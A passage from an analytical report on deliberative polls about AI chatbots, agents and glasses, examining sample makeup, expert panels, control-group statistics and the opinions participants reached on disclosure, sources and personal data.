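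In a poll on AI, familiarity with the technology may give people more authority in the discussion than gender or income does. About 60 percent of the American participants in 2023 had used a chatbot, so a typical group of ten had six users, while a group that matched the public would have had two or three. Weighting can correct the ratings afterward, but it can't change who took part in the discussion. Chang and colleagues report that users and non-users generally moved toward each other, which is evidence against one side dominating, but non-users still heard far more from users than they would have in a representative group.

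Random assignment also cannot create disagreement that the sample lacks. Before deliberation, 18.2 percent of the American participants in the poll on glasses supported letting the glasses decide when to record. A random group of ten would have about a 13 percent chance (0.818¹⁰) of including no supporter. The proposal's average rating started low and fell further, toward the nearer extreme. Participants may have learned about risks they had overlooked, or opponents may have encouraged one another. The lab could compare groups that had a supporter with groups that had none. If opposition grew mainly where nobody defended the proposal, the makeup of the groups would explain much of the drop.

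### Sanders's objection to the norms of discussion

The political scientist Lynn Sanders raised a deeper objection in *Against Deliberation* (1997). Studies of juries had found that women, people of color and poorer people spoke less than well-off white men, were interrupted more and were almost never chosen as foreman. Sanders argued that fair rules would not solve this, because listeners decide whom to take seriously partly by who is speaking and how. Calm, general arguments sound reasonable, and people with more education have more practice making them. Someone who speaks from anger or personal experience may get equal time and still have no influence. Sanders proposed giving more room to testimony, in which people tell their own stories without having to present them as arguments.

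The Carnegie Endowment (2025) shares part of this concern, observing that deliberative forums have in practice emphasized rational, empirical argument and that professionals and college graduates often dominate them.

Defenders reply that deliberative polls lack several features that make juries unequal. The polls have no foreman and no verdict, and participants give their final ratings in private. Siu (2017) tested the objection in *Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality*, using five American polls from 2002 to 2005 with 1,474 participants in 99 groups. Men and women did not differ significantly in how long they spoke, how many words they used or how many statements they made. In the poll on health care and education, nonwhite participants spoke for an average of 20 minutes each, and white participants for 13. People who talked more did not move their groups toward their own opinions.

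Siu also looked at whether groups moved toward the views of their more privileged members. On average, 54 percent moved toward the opinions of the more educated and 51.5 percent toward those of men, both close to the 50 percent expected by chance. But in one of the five polls, 71 percent moved toward the opinions of the more educated.

These findings are a good answer to the complaint about speaking time, but weaker evidence on whether listeners take everyone equally seriously. Siu found that better-educated groups gave fewer reasons than less-educated groups, which contradicts the idea that only educated people can argue. But counting reasons assumes that a good contribution has the form of an argument, an assumption Sanders rejected. The polls also had human moderators, who could pause a speaker or move someone up the queue, so the results may not carry over to the software.

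The software's 45-second turns could make the problem worse. They suit a participant who can state a position and a reason in two sentences, but not one who wants to describe how her widowed father came to depend on a chatbot. The available vocabulary may also favor some participants. *Democratic Equality beyond Deliberation* argues that when shared concepts mostly reflect the perspective of advantaged groups, marginalized people have trouble making themselves understood even under the best rules. The 2023 poll used designers' terms, "conversational tactics" and "user experience," for what the daughter might call manipulation.

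Organizers can easily fix part of this. The platform lets them set the length of a turn, so they could start each topic with a round in which everyone has two minutes to describe an experience with the technology or a reason for avoiding it. This would take 20 minutes in a group of ten, so the agenda would have to be even shorter.

### From the groups' questions to the panel

In the last 15 minutes of a session, each participant can submit a question for the experts. Each participant then ranks the questions, and the software combines the rankings with a Borda count. If there are five questions, a participant's first choice gets four points, the second gets three, and so on down to zero. The group edits the questions, starting with the highest-scoring one, and then votes for two to send to the plenary session.

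In 2023, the participants in each country would have filled about 40 groups, enough to produce 80 questions. A one-hour panel that spends four minutes on each question can answer 15. According to Gelauff and colleagues, since April 2025 the platform has been able to use AI to cluster similar questions and produce a representative list within minutes. The organizers can use the participants' own wording or let the AI write a new question for each cluster. Speed matters because participants may leave if they have to wait for the panel.

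An AI-written question is likely to be blander than the ones it replaces. If one group asks whether Meta's staff watch recordings from people's bedrooms and five others ask about data protection, the panel may get a question about how companies safeguard privacy, which an expert can answer without saying whether staff watch the recordings. Organizers should use the participants' wording wherever possible and publish every submitted question next to the final list. They could also draw two or three questions at random, so that unusual ones have a chance of being asked.

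The panel answers questions in front of all the participants, who then return to small groups for the next part of the agenda. These answers are also the main chance to correct errors from the discussions, since neither the software nor a human moderator corrects them. Staff can read transcripts while the groups are still talking, so if several groups believe that a chatbot forgets everything when the user closes the window, staff could ask the panel to explain what the chatbot keeps.

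Chang and colleagues describe the 2023 panelists as "competing experts," but a fair competition is hard to define for AI. A panel on a new prison could have two experts in favor and two against, but AI experts disagree about several things at once. They may dispute how reliable agents will be in two years, how much harm a loss of privacy does, or whether companies can be trusted to regulate themselves. A company engineer and a privacy lawyer would balance each other on data collection, but both might assume the product works as advertised.

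For each main proposal, organizers should find at least one panelist who would support it and one who would oppose it, and add someone who can dispute the technical claims. The polling that Dai described found that AI experts tend to be more positive about the technology than the American public, so a panel that matched the range of expert opinion would often lack anyone to speak for the public's doubts. Organizers do not need an expert to deny claims for which the evidence is clear, such as that language models sometimes state falsehoods as fact. Panelists should also state who pays them, because many people with relevant expertise work for AI companies or receive funding from them.

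The plenary session is a weaker check on the briefing when panelists come from the committee that vetted it, as many did in 2023. If the whole committee missed an objection, participants will not find it in the reading, and those panelists are unlikely to raise it. So at least half of the panel should not have worked on the briefing, and an organization critical of the sponsor should choose one of these outside panelists. They may contradict the briefing by mistake, so they should read it beforehand.

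### Signs that a session failed

Participants' ratings are a poor guide to whether a session went well. In 2023, participants in all four countries rated the event at least 8 out of 10, according to Chang and colleagues. But people who found it pointless were probably less likely to stay for the final survey, and a group can enjoy a conversation in which everyone agrees.

Attendance is more informative. Gelauff and colleagues list the scheduled hours of small-group discussion for each poll and the total time participants spent in the groups. The averages below are that total divided by the number of people assigned to a group.

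| Poll | People assigned to a group | Scheduled hours | Average hours attended | Attended (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaverse, 2022 | 7,863 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 48 |
| Chatbots, 2023 | 1,602 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 53 |
| AI agents, 2024 | 911 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 68 |
| AI agents, 2025 | 535 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 68 |
| AI glasses, 2025 | 600 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 34 |

Some people assigned to a group left almost at once, which lowers the averages but cannot explain most of the gap. In 2023, even if the 1,545 people in the published results accounted for all the time, they averaged 2.1 hours, so many participants must have missed sessions or left early. The low figure for the glasses may have another cause, since that forum also covered frontier AI and the schedule may include sessions that not everyone was supposed to attend. Organizers should publish how many participants attended every session and report their opinions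 separately.

Speaking times show whether a few people dominated the discussion. In a group of ten, an equal share is 10 percent, so a group in which three people used 70 percent of the time needs a closer look. Some people prefer to listen, so one quiet member is not a failure. It is more worrying if the silent people across many groups are mostly those who have never used AI or don't have a degree. Checking for this in a single poll takes little more than matching the platform's speaking records with the first survey.

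The transcripts can reveal other problems:

- Nobody mentioned one side's arguments, even though they were on the screen.
- Speakers read out positions one after another and never responded to what someone else had said.
- Two or three people repeatedly voted to move on while others were still waiting to speak.
- A false claim went unchallenged, and later speakers relied on it.
- The group's questions for the experts were ones that the first page of the briefing answers.

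Reading every transcript from a large poll would take too long, but software can do a first pass. Kim (2025), in *Do the More Advantaged Dominate Deliberation?*, used word lists and machine learning to analyze 9,810 speeches from 116 groups on the Stanford platform. Language models can also estimate the quality of each contribution, though Gelauff and colleagues call such estimates somewhat noisy. People should therefore read the transcripts of the groups that the software flags and a few chosen at random from the rest.

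Before the event, organizers should write down what counts as a failed group, for example one in which fewer than five people stayed to the end. They can then publish the results with and without the failed groups. If they set the standard only after seeing the ratings, they could discard a group because they disliked its opinions.

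## Measuring opinion change with a control group

After the last session, participants rate every proposal a second time. In 2023, the American participants' average rating changed significantly on 16 of 36 proposals, meaning that chance alone would produce a change that large less than 5 percent of the time. When Chang and colleagues subtracted the change among people who had not deliberated, only four of the 16 changes were still significant. A company that compares only participants' ratings before and after can easily credit deliberation with changes it may not have caused.

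### Subtracting the controls' change

Besides seeing the same news as the participants, the controls were also answering the questions for the second time. Researchers use their ratings to calculate a difference in differences:

Net change = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

One proposal was that chatbots should use past conversations even if the user is not informed. American participants' average rating of it fell from 5.11 to 4.15, a drop of 0.96. Among the controls, who had not discussed the proposal, the average fell from 5.14 to 4.77, a drop of 0.37, or nearly two-fifths of the participants' drop. The net change is therefore about −0.60.

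The table gives this result and four others from 2023. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a net change at least as large as the one observed.

| Proposal | Country | Participants | Controls | Net change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations, user not informed | United States | 5.11 to 4.15 | 5.14 to 4.77 | −0.60 | below 0.01 |
| Use past conversations, user not informed | Brazil | 5.08 to 4.02 | 5.75 to 5.85 | −1.15 | below 0.001 |
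| As humanlike as possible, user not informed | Germany | 2.76 to 2.07 | 3.53 to 3.02 | −0.19 | not significant |
| Help users conduct relationships, other person not informed | Germany | 3.16 to 3.04 | 3.88 to 3.31 | +0.45 | below 0.05 |
| Take information primarily from the user's national organizations | Germany | 5.32 to 5.80 | 6.02 to 5.49 | +1.01 | below 0.001 |

Among German participants, support for humanlike chatbots that do not inform the user fell by 0.69, but it also fell by 0.50 in the control group. The difference of 0.19 is too small to distinguish from chance. Tested without the controls, the participants' drop has a p-value below 0.001 and could easily be attributed to people thinking harder about deception. The controls' support fell for unknown reasons, possibly the news or having seen the question before. Dropout cannot explain the fall, because both averages cover the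 same 236 controls.

The German participants still ended up firmly against the proposal. A company deciding whether its chatbot should disclose that it is a machine should look at their final rating of 2.07, which does not depend on the control group. The net change matters for judging whether deliberation added anything that an ordinary survey of the same people would have missed.

The German result on relationships is stranger. Participants' support for secret AI help fell only slightly, while the controls became much more opposed, so the net change is positive and significant. If taken literally, this means deliberation made Germans more favorable to such help than they would otherwise have been. That is possible if something in the news was turning Germans against it and the discussions offset the effect, but the controls' drop is at least as likely to have been a fluke.

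In some polls the control group makes little difference. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) describes a Norwegian deliberative poll held in June and September 2022. Participants discussed whether public agencies should use AI to settle refugees, to choose which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, and to decide on parole. According to the study's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), support among the 118 participants rose by 0.86 to 0.95 points on a seven-point scale, while the average among the 89 controls moved by at most 0.07. Both events took place before ChatGPT came out, when few Norwegians would have read much about AI between two surveys. By October 2023 AI was widely discussed, so a control group was more necessary.

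For the poll on AI glasses, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab compared participants with controls only before the event and published no net changes. The fall in support for always-on glasses, like the German drop of 0.69, is therefore the change among participants, without subtracting any change among controls. The controls also answered the second survey, so the lab could publish the net changes without collecting more data.

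### What the subtraction assumes

Difference in differences relies on parallel trends, the assumption that both groups' average ratings would have changed by the same amount if the event had never taken place. In the notation of *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025), it reads:

E(*Y*₁⁰ − *Y*₀⁰ | *A*) = E(*Y*₁⁰ − *Y*₀⁰)

Here *Y*₀⁰ and *Y*₁⁰ are the ratings a person would give at the first and second measurements without the event, *A* records whether the person took part, and E is the average. The groups can start from different average ratings, as long as those averages would have changed by the same amount without the event.

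Nobody can observe *Y*₁⁰ for participants, because they did deliberate. Economists often use several earlier years of data to check whether two groups had been changing in parallel. A deliberative poll usually has only one survey before the event, which rules out that check. Organizers could add a short survey of both groups a month earlier, on perhaps ten of the proposals. If the difference between the groups had already been growing, the net changes would deserve much less trust.

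The participants gave up a weekend to talk about chatbots, so they may follow AI news more closely than the controls. If so, an AI scandal in the same month would change their opinions more. The controls had also said they were interested in taking part, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

*MSE-Optimal Difference-in-Differences Estimator* (2026) lists two further assumptions, that people do not change their behavior in anticipation of the treatment and that the treatment does not affect untreated people. Both are fairly safe here. The 2023 organizers interviewed people before inviting them, so few would have read about chatbots in preparation. A participant might have described the weekend to somebody in the control group, but this must have been rare with a few hundred people spread across a country.

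A less obvious difficulty is that the result depends on whether change is measured in points or percentages. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) explains that two groups that move in parallel in points usually do not in percentages. The German controls' rating of humanlike chatbots without disclosure fell by 14 percent, from 3.53 to 3.02. If participants would also have lost 14 percent without deliberating, they would have gone from 2.76 to 2.36. They ended at 2.07, so the net change would be −0.29 instead of the −0.19 measured in points. Both estimates are small, and the choice hardly matters in this case. It matters more when one group starts close to the end of the rating scale and has little room left to move. Organizers should choose between points and percentages before they see the results.

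### Thirty significant results out of 144

Chang and colleagues calculated a net change for 36 proposals in four countries, which makes 144 comparisons. If deliberation had no effect, about seven of these (5 percent) would be significant by chance. They found 30 significant changes, so deliberation almost certainly changed some opinions. But perhaps a quarter of the 30 are due to chance, and the table doesn't show which ones.

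| Significance level | Expected by chance | Found |
|---|---|---|
| p below 0.05 | 7.2 | 30 |
| p below 0.01 | 1.4 | 10 |
| p below 0.001 | 0.1 | 4 |

Spain had 11 of the 30, Germany eight, Brazil seven and the United States four.

One common remedy for false positives across many tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. A result here would need a p-value below 0.05/144, or about 0.00035. This very strict threshold keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5 percent. Chang and colleagues give ranges instead of exact p-values, so readers can't tell how many of the four strongest results would pass.

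The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It is designed to keep false positives to about 5 percent of reported results. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the *k*th one with a limit of *k*/144 × 0.05, and keeps every result up to the last one at or below its limit. The published p-value ranges are enough to apply the procedure approximately. The fourth-smallest p-value is below 0.001 and its limit is 0.0014, so at least four results remain significant. The 11th is 0.01 or higher, and the limit does not reach 0.01 until the 29th. In practice, between four and ten of the 30 results remain significant. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab used this kind of correction in its report on glasses when it compared participants by education. It would have been just as useful for the 2023 net changes.

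The results on past conversations form a pattern, which a correction does not test for. Three of the 2023 proposals concerned past conversations, making 12 comparisons across the four countries. Seven of the 12 were significant, compared with 23 of the other 132. Three of the four results with p-values below 0.001 were also about past conversations. The net change was negative in all four countries for the proposal that the chatbot use these conversations without telling anyone, and positive in all four for the proposal that users know and be able to access and delete their history. Four separate samples are unlikely to agree this way by chance. There is much less evidence for an isolated result, such as the one on secret help with relationships, particularly since Brazil's net change on that proposal was −0.73.

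Organizers can avoid much of this trouble by naming a few main proposals before the event. With five main proposals, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.01 instead of 0.00035. The organizers can still test all the others, but should describe those results as hypotheses for later studies to test.

Most of the net changes were not significant, but deliberation may still have affected opinions on those proposals. Apart from the question on how often a chatbot should say that it is a bot, which had only four possible answers, no net change smaller than 0.43 points reached significance. Half the participants could each have moved by 0.8 points without producing a significant result.

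The small control group is part of the reason. Its average change has its own sampling error, so subtracting it from the participants' change makes the result less precise. With 393 American participants and about 240 controls, the margin of error for the net change is roughly 62 percent wider than for the participants' change alone, if individual ratings vary equally in both groups. This wider margin explains why many of the 12 American results disappeared. For example, support for humanlike chatbots without disclosure fell by 0.54 among the participants and 0.12 among the controls, but the net drop of 0.42 was too imprecise to be statistically significant.

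Controls are also the cheapest people to add, since they only fill in two surveys. With 800 of them, the American margins would have been about a quarter narrower. *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* (Candel and van Breukelen, 2026) gives a formula for dividing a budget efficiently between people treated in groups and people who are not. If a participant costs 16 times as much as a control, including recruitment, incentives and staff, and participants meet in groups of ten whose members' changes are slightly correlated, the formula gives about 3.3 controls per participant. The 2023 poll had 0.7, and later polls had somewhat more. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) reports 1,033 controls for the nearly 900 people who discussed AI agents in 2024, and the lab's October 2025 poll on AI policies had 273 controls for 202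 participants nationally.

### Opinions that move in groups

The standard tests treat every participant as independent evidence. But ten people who spent the weekend in one group provide less information than ten strangers, because they heard the same stories and the same mistakes. If one of them described how a chatbot had repeated something private, several of the others might have lowered their ratings in response.

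Researchers measure this with the intracluster correlation, *ρ*, the share of the variation that lies between groups. With *n* people per group, the variance of the participants' average grows by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*. For ten people per group and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.45. The standard error, and with it the margin of error, grows by a factor of √1.45, or about 20 percent.

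The controls never met one another, so their average needs no such correction. Candel and van Breukelen give the variance of the difference between the two groups, which in the simplest case is proportional to:

(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*N*ₚ + 1/*N*꜀

*N*ₚ is the number of participants and *N*꜀ the number of controls. For the American sample, grouping widens the error of the net change by only about 8 percent, because most of that error comes from the small control group. If the correlation were 0.10, the increase would be about 16 percent. The results on past conversations in Brazil and Spain would remain significant after either correction, but some results with p-values just under 0.05 could lose significance. For instance, a p-value of 0.046 for a net change would rise to about 0.065 after the 8 percent correction.

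According to the notes under their tables, Chang and colleagues used paired and independent t-tests, neither of which accounts for participants having deliberated in groups. Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare group therapy with no treatment. Candlish, Teare and colleagues (2018), in *Appropriate statistical methods for analysing partially nested randomised controlled trials*, simulated many such trials and compared six ways of analyzing them. Every method estimated the average effect correctly, but ignoring even a small correlation between members of the same group produced too many false positives. They recommend a model that includes group effects for the treated people only and lets individual variation differ between treated people and controls. The model works less well with three to six groups, but a country in the 2023 poll had around 40.

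The lab has each participant's group and ratings, so it can calculate the correlation *ρ* for every proposal and publish it. Organizers could also use it to see how much the luck of the group assignment mattered. If participants change groups between sessions, the calculation has to account for each group they sat in.

No model can correct for the plenary session in the same way, because everyone in a country hears the same experts. If one panelist was unusually persuasive about privacy, all 393 Americans heard her, and the standard error doesn't include her influence. Another poll with an equally good panel could produce a different net change. The only remedy is to repeat the event with other experts or split the participants between two panels.

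### Whether the controls were comparable

A control group works best when its members are chosen at random. Chang and colleagues do not say whether the organizers of the 2023 poll randomly divided the interested people into invitees and controls. Even if they did, the groups that finished were no longer random, because only about 39 percent of the invited people completed the poll, compared with 74 percent of the controls. Participants had to be willing to spend a weekend on chatbots, while controls only had to answer another survey.

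In the United States, Spain and Brazil, participants and controls gave similar ratings before the event. They differed significantly on one, two and three proposals respectively, and chance alone would produce about two. In Germany they differed on 13 of 36. The German participants were more cautious than the controls. They were less favorable to romance with chatbots, humanlike design without disclosure and the use of online activity, and more favorable to relying on scientific sources and bodies like the World Health Organization.

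Chang and colleagues call these differences small and point out that the two groups were always on the same side of the scale. But the largest gap, on whether informed users may have romantic relationships with chatbots, was about 1.1 points. That is more than the largest net change found in Germany, so by that standard every effect of deliberation on the German participants was also small.

A difference in differences allows for different starting points, so the initial gaps between the groups do not automatically bias it. They do bias it when part of a gap is temporary, for instance because several participants happened to answer harshly on the day of the first survey. Those people would probably answer less harshly the second time whatever they did in between, and the calculation would count that shift as an effect of deliberation. Five of Germany's eight significant net changes were on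 proposals where the groups had differed at the start, and all five moved the participants in the direction that closed the gap. Deliberation may have drawn cautious Germans toward the middle, but temporary gaps would have produced the same pattern.

An analysis of covariance predicts people's final ratings from their first ones and tests whether participants ended up higher or lower than predicted. For the proposal on romance, German participants went from 3.77 to 4.31 and controls from 4.83 to 4.76, a net change of +0.60. If each additional point on the first survey predicts only half a point on the second, which is plausible for a single question about an unfamiliar subject, the initial gap of 1.06 would shrink to 0.53 without deliberation. The actual gap afterward was 0.45, so the estimated effect of deliberation would be 0.08 instead of 0.60.

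Subtraction is better if the gap reflects a lasting difference between the kinds of people in the two groups, and the analysis of covariance is better if the gap arose by chance. Germany had 13 differences, probably some of each kind. The lab can use the controls to estimate how well first ratings predict second ones, and it should publish the results of both methods. The two results would agree for past conversations in the United States, because the groups started 0.03 apart.

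After the event, the organizers sent the second survey only to the controls and the people who had attended. If they had also sent it to the 2,429 invited people who did not become participants, they could have made a better comparison, between all the invitees and all the controls. This comparison measures the effect of being invited. If people were assigned to the two groups at random, willingness to attend cannot distort the result, because both groups contain the same mixture of willing and unwilling people.

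To estimate the effect on people who attended, divide the difference in opinion change between invitees and controls by the share of invitees who took part. Suppose the American invitees' ratings of some proposal had fallen by 0.24 more than the controls' ratings. Since 40.6 percent of the invitees took part, the effect on participants would be −0.24/0.406, or about −0.59. The calculation assumes that an invitation by itself changes nobody's mind, which would be slightly wrong if some invitees read the briefing and then stayed home. The division also magnifies the sampling error, and some absentees would ignore the survey. Still, a short questionnaire with a small payment would cost little compared with the event, and organizers should send one every time.

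### When fewer people say "don't know"

Companies and journalists usually report the percentage of participants who support a proposal. That percentage can rise even when hardly anyone likes the proposal more than before. This happened with several proposals among American participants in the poll on AI glasses.

| Who should decide how people use AI glasses | Oppose (%) | Support (%) | Don't know or no answer (%) | Average rating |
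|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments, in public | 48.8 to 46.4 | 31.6 to 38.9 | 10.6 to 3.2 | 4.05 to 4.25 |
| Companies, in public | 58.7 to 63.2 | 22.7 to 23.9 | 9.9 to 2.2 | 3.06 to 3.18 |
| Individuals, at work or school | 30.8 to 34.3 | 46.6 to 49.4 | 9.2 to 2.2 | 5.70 to 5.55 |

Support for government rules in public rose by 7.3 points, but about a third of that increase came from having fewer people without an opinion. The share who said "don't know" or gave no answer fell by 7.4 points, and among people who gave a rating, support rose from 35.3 to 40.2 percent. The average rating rose by only 0.2, a change that could easily be chance (p = 0.377).

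In the other two rows, support and opposition both rose. Support for letting individuals decide how to use their glasses at work grew by almost 3 points and opposition by more than 3, while the average fell slightly. A company that favored the idea and a critic of it could each truthfully announce that their side had grown.

One purpose of a deliberative poll is to help people form an opinion, so a drop in "don't know" answers is worth reporting, but not as persuasion. A comparison of the same people's average ratings before and after the event has to leave out everyone who first answered "don't know", and the event may have mattered most to them.

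Organizers can avoid both problems by publishing a table that compares people's answers before and after the event. It would show how many of those who first said "don't know" later supported the proposal, opposed it or chose the middle, and how many people who already had a view changed it. Organizers should publish the same table for the control group. Some controls probably form an opinion just because they were surveyed twice, and without their figures the event seems to have caused the whole drop in "don't know" answers.

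### Facts from the briefing

The claim that deliberation produces informed opinions rests partly on a quiz. In 2023, participants answered the same five questions about chatbots before and after the event. In every country, scores rose most on the question about what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate. The share of correct answers to that question rose from 39.5 to 60.0 percent in Germany, but only from 25.3 to 32.7 percent in Brazil. On the questions with a single right answer, Chang and colleagues found that correct answers rose as "don't know" answers fell, so people were mostly learning something new rather than abandoning a false belief.

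The briefing materials contained every answer to the quiz, so the quiz measures whether participants absorbed the briefing. A briefing of one-sided but accurate facts would produce equally large gains in quiz scores. The quiz cannot show whether participants learned what they would have needed to know to disagree with the briefing's writers.

The results are modest even as a measure of what the briefing taught. After a weekend on the subject, fewer than half the participants in each country could pick the accurate definition of how chatbots work. In Brazil, the share fell from 38.2 to 36.5 percent. This does not discredit the ratings, because a person can reasonably judge whether a chatbot should admit to being a machine without knowing how engineers train it. But it suggests that the term "informed" needs some qualification.

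The published knowledge results also cover only participants. Some of the gain could have happened without the event, since anyone who sees a question about hallucinations may look up the word before the next survey. The Norwegian study included controls but asked people to rate their own knowledge of AI. On a five-point scale, participants' ratings improved by 0.39 and the controls' by 0.01. But such ratings partly measure confidence, and a day of listening to experts can make people feel better informed than they are.

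A more useful quiz would ask about facts directly relevant to the proposals, such as whether deleting a conversation also removes it from a company's training data. Supporters and opponents of a proposal could each nominate a few questions, including some that the briefing does not answer. The control group should take the quiz too.

### What the control group cannot show

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab describes the control group's main purpose as demonstrating that changes after deliberation result from the event. At best, a net change shows the combined effect of everything the participants received and the controls did not, including the reading, the videos, the small groups, the experts, and a weekend with other people who had volunteered to talk about AI. A large net change could come entirely from one argument in the briefing rather than from the discussions. To find out which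 part changed opinions, organizers have to vary which parts each group of participants receives.

The same limit applies to outcomes other than the proposals. In *Rebuilding Trust?*, Kim, Dale and Tsoir use difference in differences on the 2023 data to estimate how the event affected participants' trust in other people and in Meta, its sponsor. Even a clear effect on trust in Meta would not show whether people were responding to being consulted, to what the briefing said about the company's products, or to a pleasant conversation with strangers.

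Because of this limit, comparison with a control group can't settle the dispute over framing. If Meta had written the briefing alone and left out every serious objection to storing conversations, the participants' ratings would probably have risen while the controls' stayed the same, and the net change would have been large and highly significant. The calculation would not distinguish that change from the effect of a fair briefing.

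## What the polls on AI behavior have found

For the 2023 poll on chatbots, readers can compare each change in opinion with the change in the control group. They cannot do this with the reports on AI glasses or the summaries of the two polls on AI agents, so those are better evidence of participants' final opinions than of how deliberation changed them. Opinions that hardly changed are some of the most useful findings, because participants kept them after hours of hearing the case against them.

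### How often a chatbot should say it is a machine

In 2023, participants picked one of four answers to this question. The table gives Chang and colleagues' percentages for each answer before and after deliberation. The last row is the sum of the first two.

| A chatbot should say it is a bot | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With every reply | 28.0 to 26.5 | 19.9 to 11.6 | 21.6 to 6.4 | 33.6 to 19.1 |
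| Periodically, such as every few questions | 18.5 to 21.8 | 26.6 to 35.4 | 29.4 to 43.0 | 27.2 to 36.6 |
| Once, at registration | 37.3 to 43.2 | 47.3 to 49.4 | 39.3 to 44.9 | 30.4 to 38.7 |
| Never, because users should assume it | 11.9 to 4.0 | 4.2 to 2.6 | 5.2 to 4.6 | 5.5 to 3.3 |
| More than once (every reply or periodically) | 46.5 to 48.3 | 46.5 to 47.0 | 51.0 to 49.4 | 60.8 to 55.7 |

Deliberation mostly changed how often participants wanted reminders. Outside Brazil, support for a reminder with every reply fell considerably, and support for periodic reminders rose by about the same amount. The share who wanted more than one reminder changed much less, by under two points in Brazil, Germany and Spain and by five points in the United States.

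After deliberation, a single notice at registration was the most popular answer in all four countries, but it did not win a majority in any of them. In the United States, 55.7 percent of Americans wanted more than one notice, so a company that gave only one would disappoint them. Periodic reminders would be a better compromise there because they fall between the two other popular answers.

Comparison with the control group supports part of this. In the United States and Spain, participants moved about 0.2 steps further toward less frequent reminders than the controls did, a statistically significant difference. In Brazil and Germany, the net change was close to zero. But the underlying averages match the published percentages only if "don't know" counts as a fifth step beyond "never," which makes no sense on a scale of frequency. Fewer participants in the United States and Spain said "don't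 know" afterward, so this coding understates their shift. The report gives only averages for the controls, so the lab would have to recalculate the net changes.

The strongest finding is that people want to be told when they are dealing with AI. After deliberating, fewer than 5 percent of participants in any country thought this was unnecessary. Later polls on other products and in other countries found a similar demand. In 2024, according to Stanford CDDRL, participants wanted to know when an AI system was picking up on their emotions. In the 2025 poll on agents, Meta reports, Americans and Indians consistently prioritized knowing that they were dealing with an agent.

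### Which sources and whose views

After deliberation, majorities of the 2023 participants in all four countries supported AI systems relying on peer-reviewed science or major news outlets, on global bodies such as the World Health Organization, and on the user's national organizations. Support for global bodies changed by five points or less. Support for national organizations rose more, from 48 to 59 percent in the United States and from 42 to 51 percent in Germany, but only the German net change was significant. American support for scientific and major news sources also rose, from 57 to 65 percent, and the comparison with the control group does show an effect.

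On contested topics, participants had to consider whose perspectives a chatbot should present. Their answers depended heavily on human rights.

| Percentage in favor, before and after | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National organizations, whatever their human rights record | 53.5 to 43.7 | 28.3 to 30.0 | 34.5 to 34.4 | 35.3 to 38.7 |
| National organizations, unless their views conflict with human rights or marginalize some groups | 53.4 to 61.3 | 57.5 to 70.4 | 59.5 to 68.1 | 51.4 to 62.4 |
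| Local organizations, whatever their human rights record | 45.8 to 45.9 | 24.9 to 27.1 | 33.1 to 29.2 | 32.5 to 40.5 |
| Local organizations, unless their views conflict with human rights or marginalize some groups | 58.3 to 56.7 | 57.1 to 68.0 | 54.5 to 64.2 | 50.2 to 63.3 |

Before deliberation, Brazilians' support for using national organizations was the same with and without the human rights condition. Afterward, support was almost 18 points higher with the condition. In Germany, Spain and the United States, the condition already made a difference before deliberation. Once the controls' change is subtracted, the growth in support for the conditional versions is not significant, except for national organizations in Spain and local ones in Germany.

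The wording "regardless of their human rights records" must account for part of the gap, as with "even if the user is not informed." The condition also leaves the hardest decision to the company, which would have to judge whether a national church or a ruling party marginalizes anyone.

Support for chatbots drawing on international organizations, even when these conflict with local views, fell from 70.0 to 62.4 percent in Brazil and rose from 47.1 to 55.1 percent in Spain. Both net changes were significant. These opposite shifts are evidence against the briefing having pushed everyone toward one answer, but they are not conclusive because the two countries also had separate discussions and plenary sessions.

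One result is best ignored because its English wording is ambiguous. After deliberation, 77.4 percent of Brazilians and 57.7 percent of Americans agreed that chatbots should provide the tradeoffs on a topic "from the country in which they were created." "They" could mean the chatbots or the tradeoffs. An American company that took it to mean the chatbots might conclude that Brazilians want an American point of view, which few Brazilians can have intended.

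### Personal data and cultural tailoring

The 2023 participants accepted a chatbot that used past conversations as long as users knew this and could delete the conversations. They also wanted the option of standardized responses that use no personal data. Support for giving priority to such responses rose in all four countries, to between 57.0 percent in Germany and 64.6 percent in the United States, though only Brazil's net change was statistically significant.

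Many people who favored standardized responses also supported using online activity with the user's permission. In Brazil, 83.2 percent favored using online activity with permission and 61.2 percent favored standardized responses, so at least 44 percent favored both. Chang and colleagues sensibly explain that people did not mind a chatbot using their data but wanted to switch the feature on themselves.

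The 2024 poll on agents found similar views in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. According to Stanford CDDRL, participants wanted to actively choose what an agent remembers, rather than have memory on by default or be asked only once. They also wanted reminders that the agent could personalize its help.

Meta and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab differ on how much safeguards mattered to participants' support for agents that remember earlier conversations. Meta writes that participants supported this "as long as" transparency and user controls are in place, which makes their support conditional on the safeguards. The lab writes "especially if," which implies that participants would accept memory without the safeguards but prefer it with them. A product team deciding whether a delete button is essential needs the percentages in the full report.

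Participants in 2024 also preferred agents tailored to their culture or region over standardized ones. So did Americans and Indians in both polls of November 2025, according to Meta's summary of the agent poll and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables*. These results are compatible with the 2023 support for standardized responses, because "standardized" in 2023 meant responses that do not use personal data, while in the later polls it meant a design that ignores cultural differences. A person can reasonably want an agent that follows local etiquette when declining an invitation without wanting it to read their browsing history.

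Participants in the 2025 poll on agents preferred that an agent ask users about their norms instead of inferring them from location or language. Inference would work poorly for an Indian living in Texas who speaks English at work, for example, and the agent could avoid the mistake by asking a single question.

### Emotions, jokes and staying on topic

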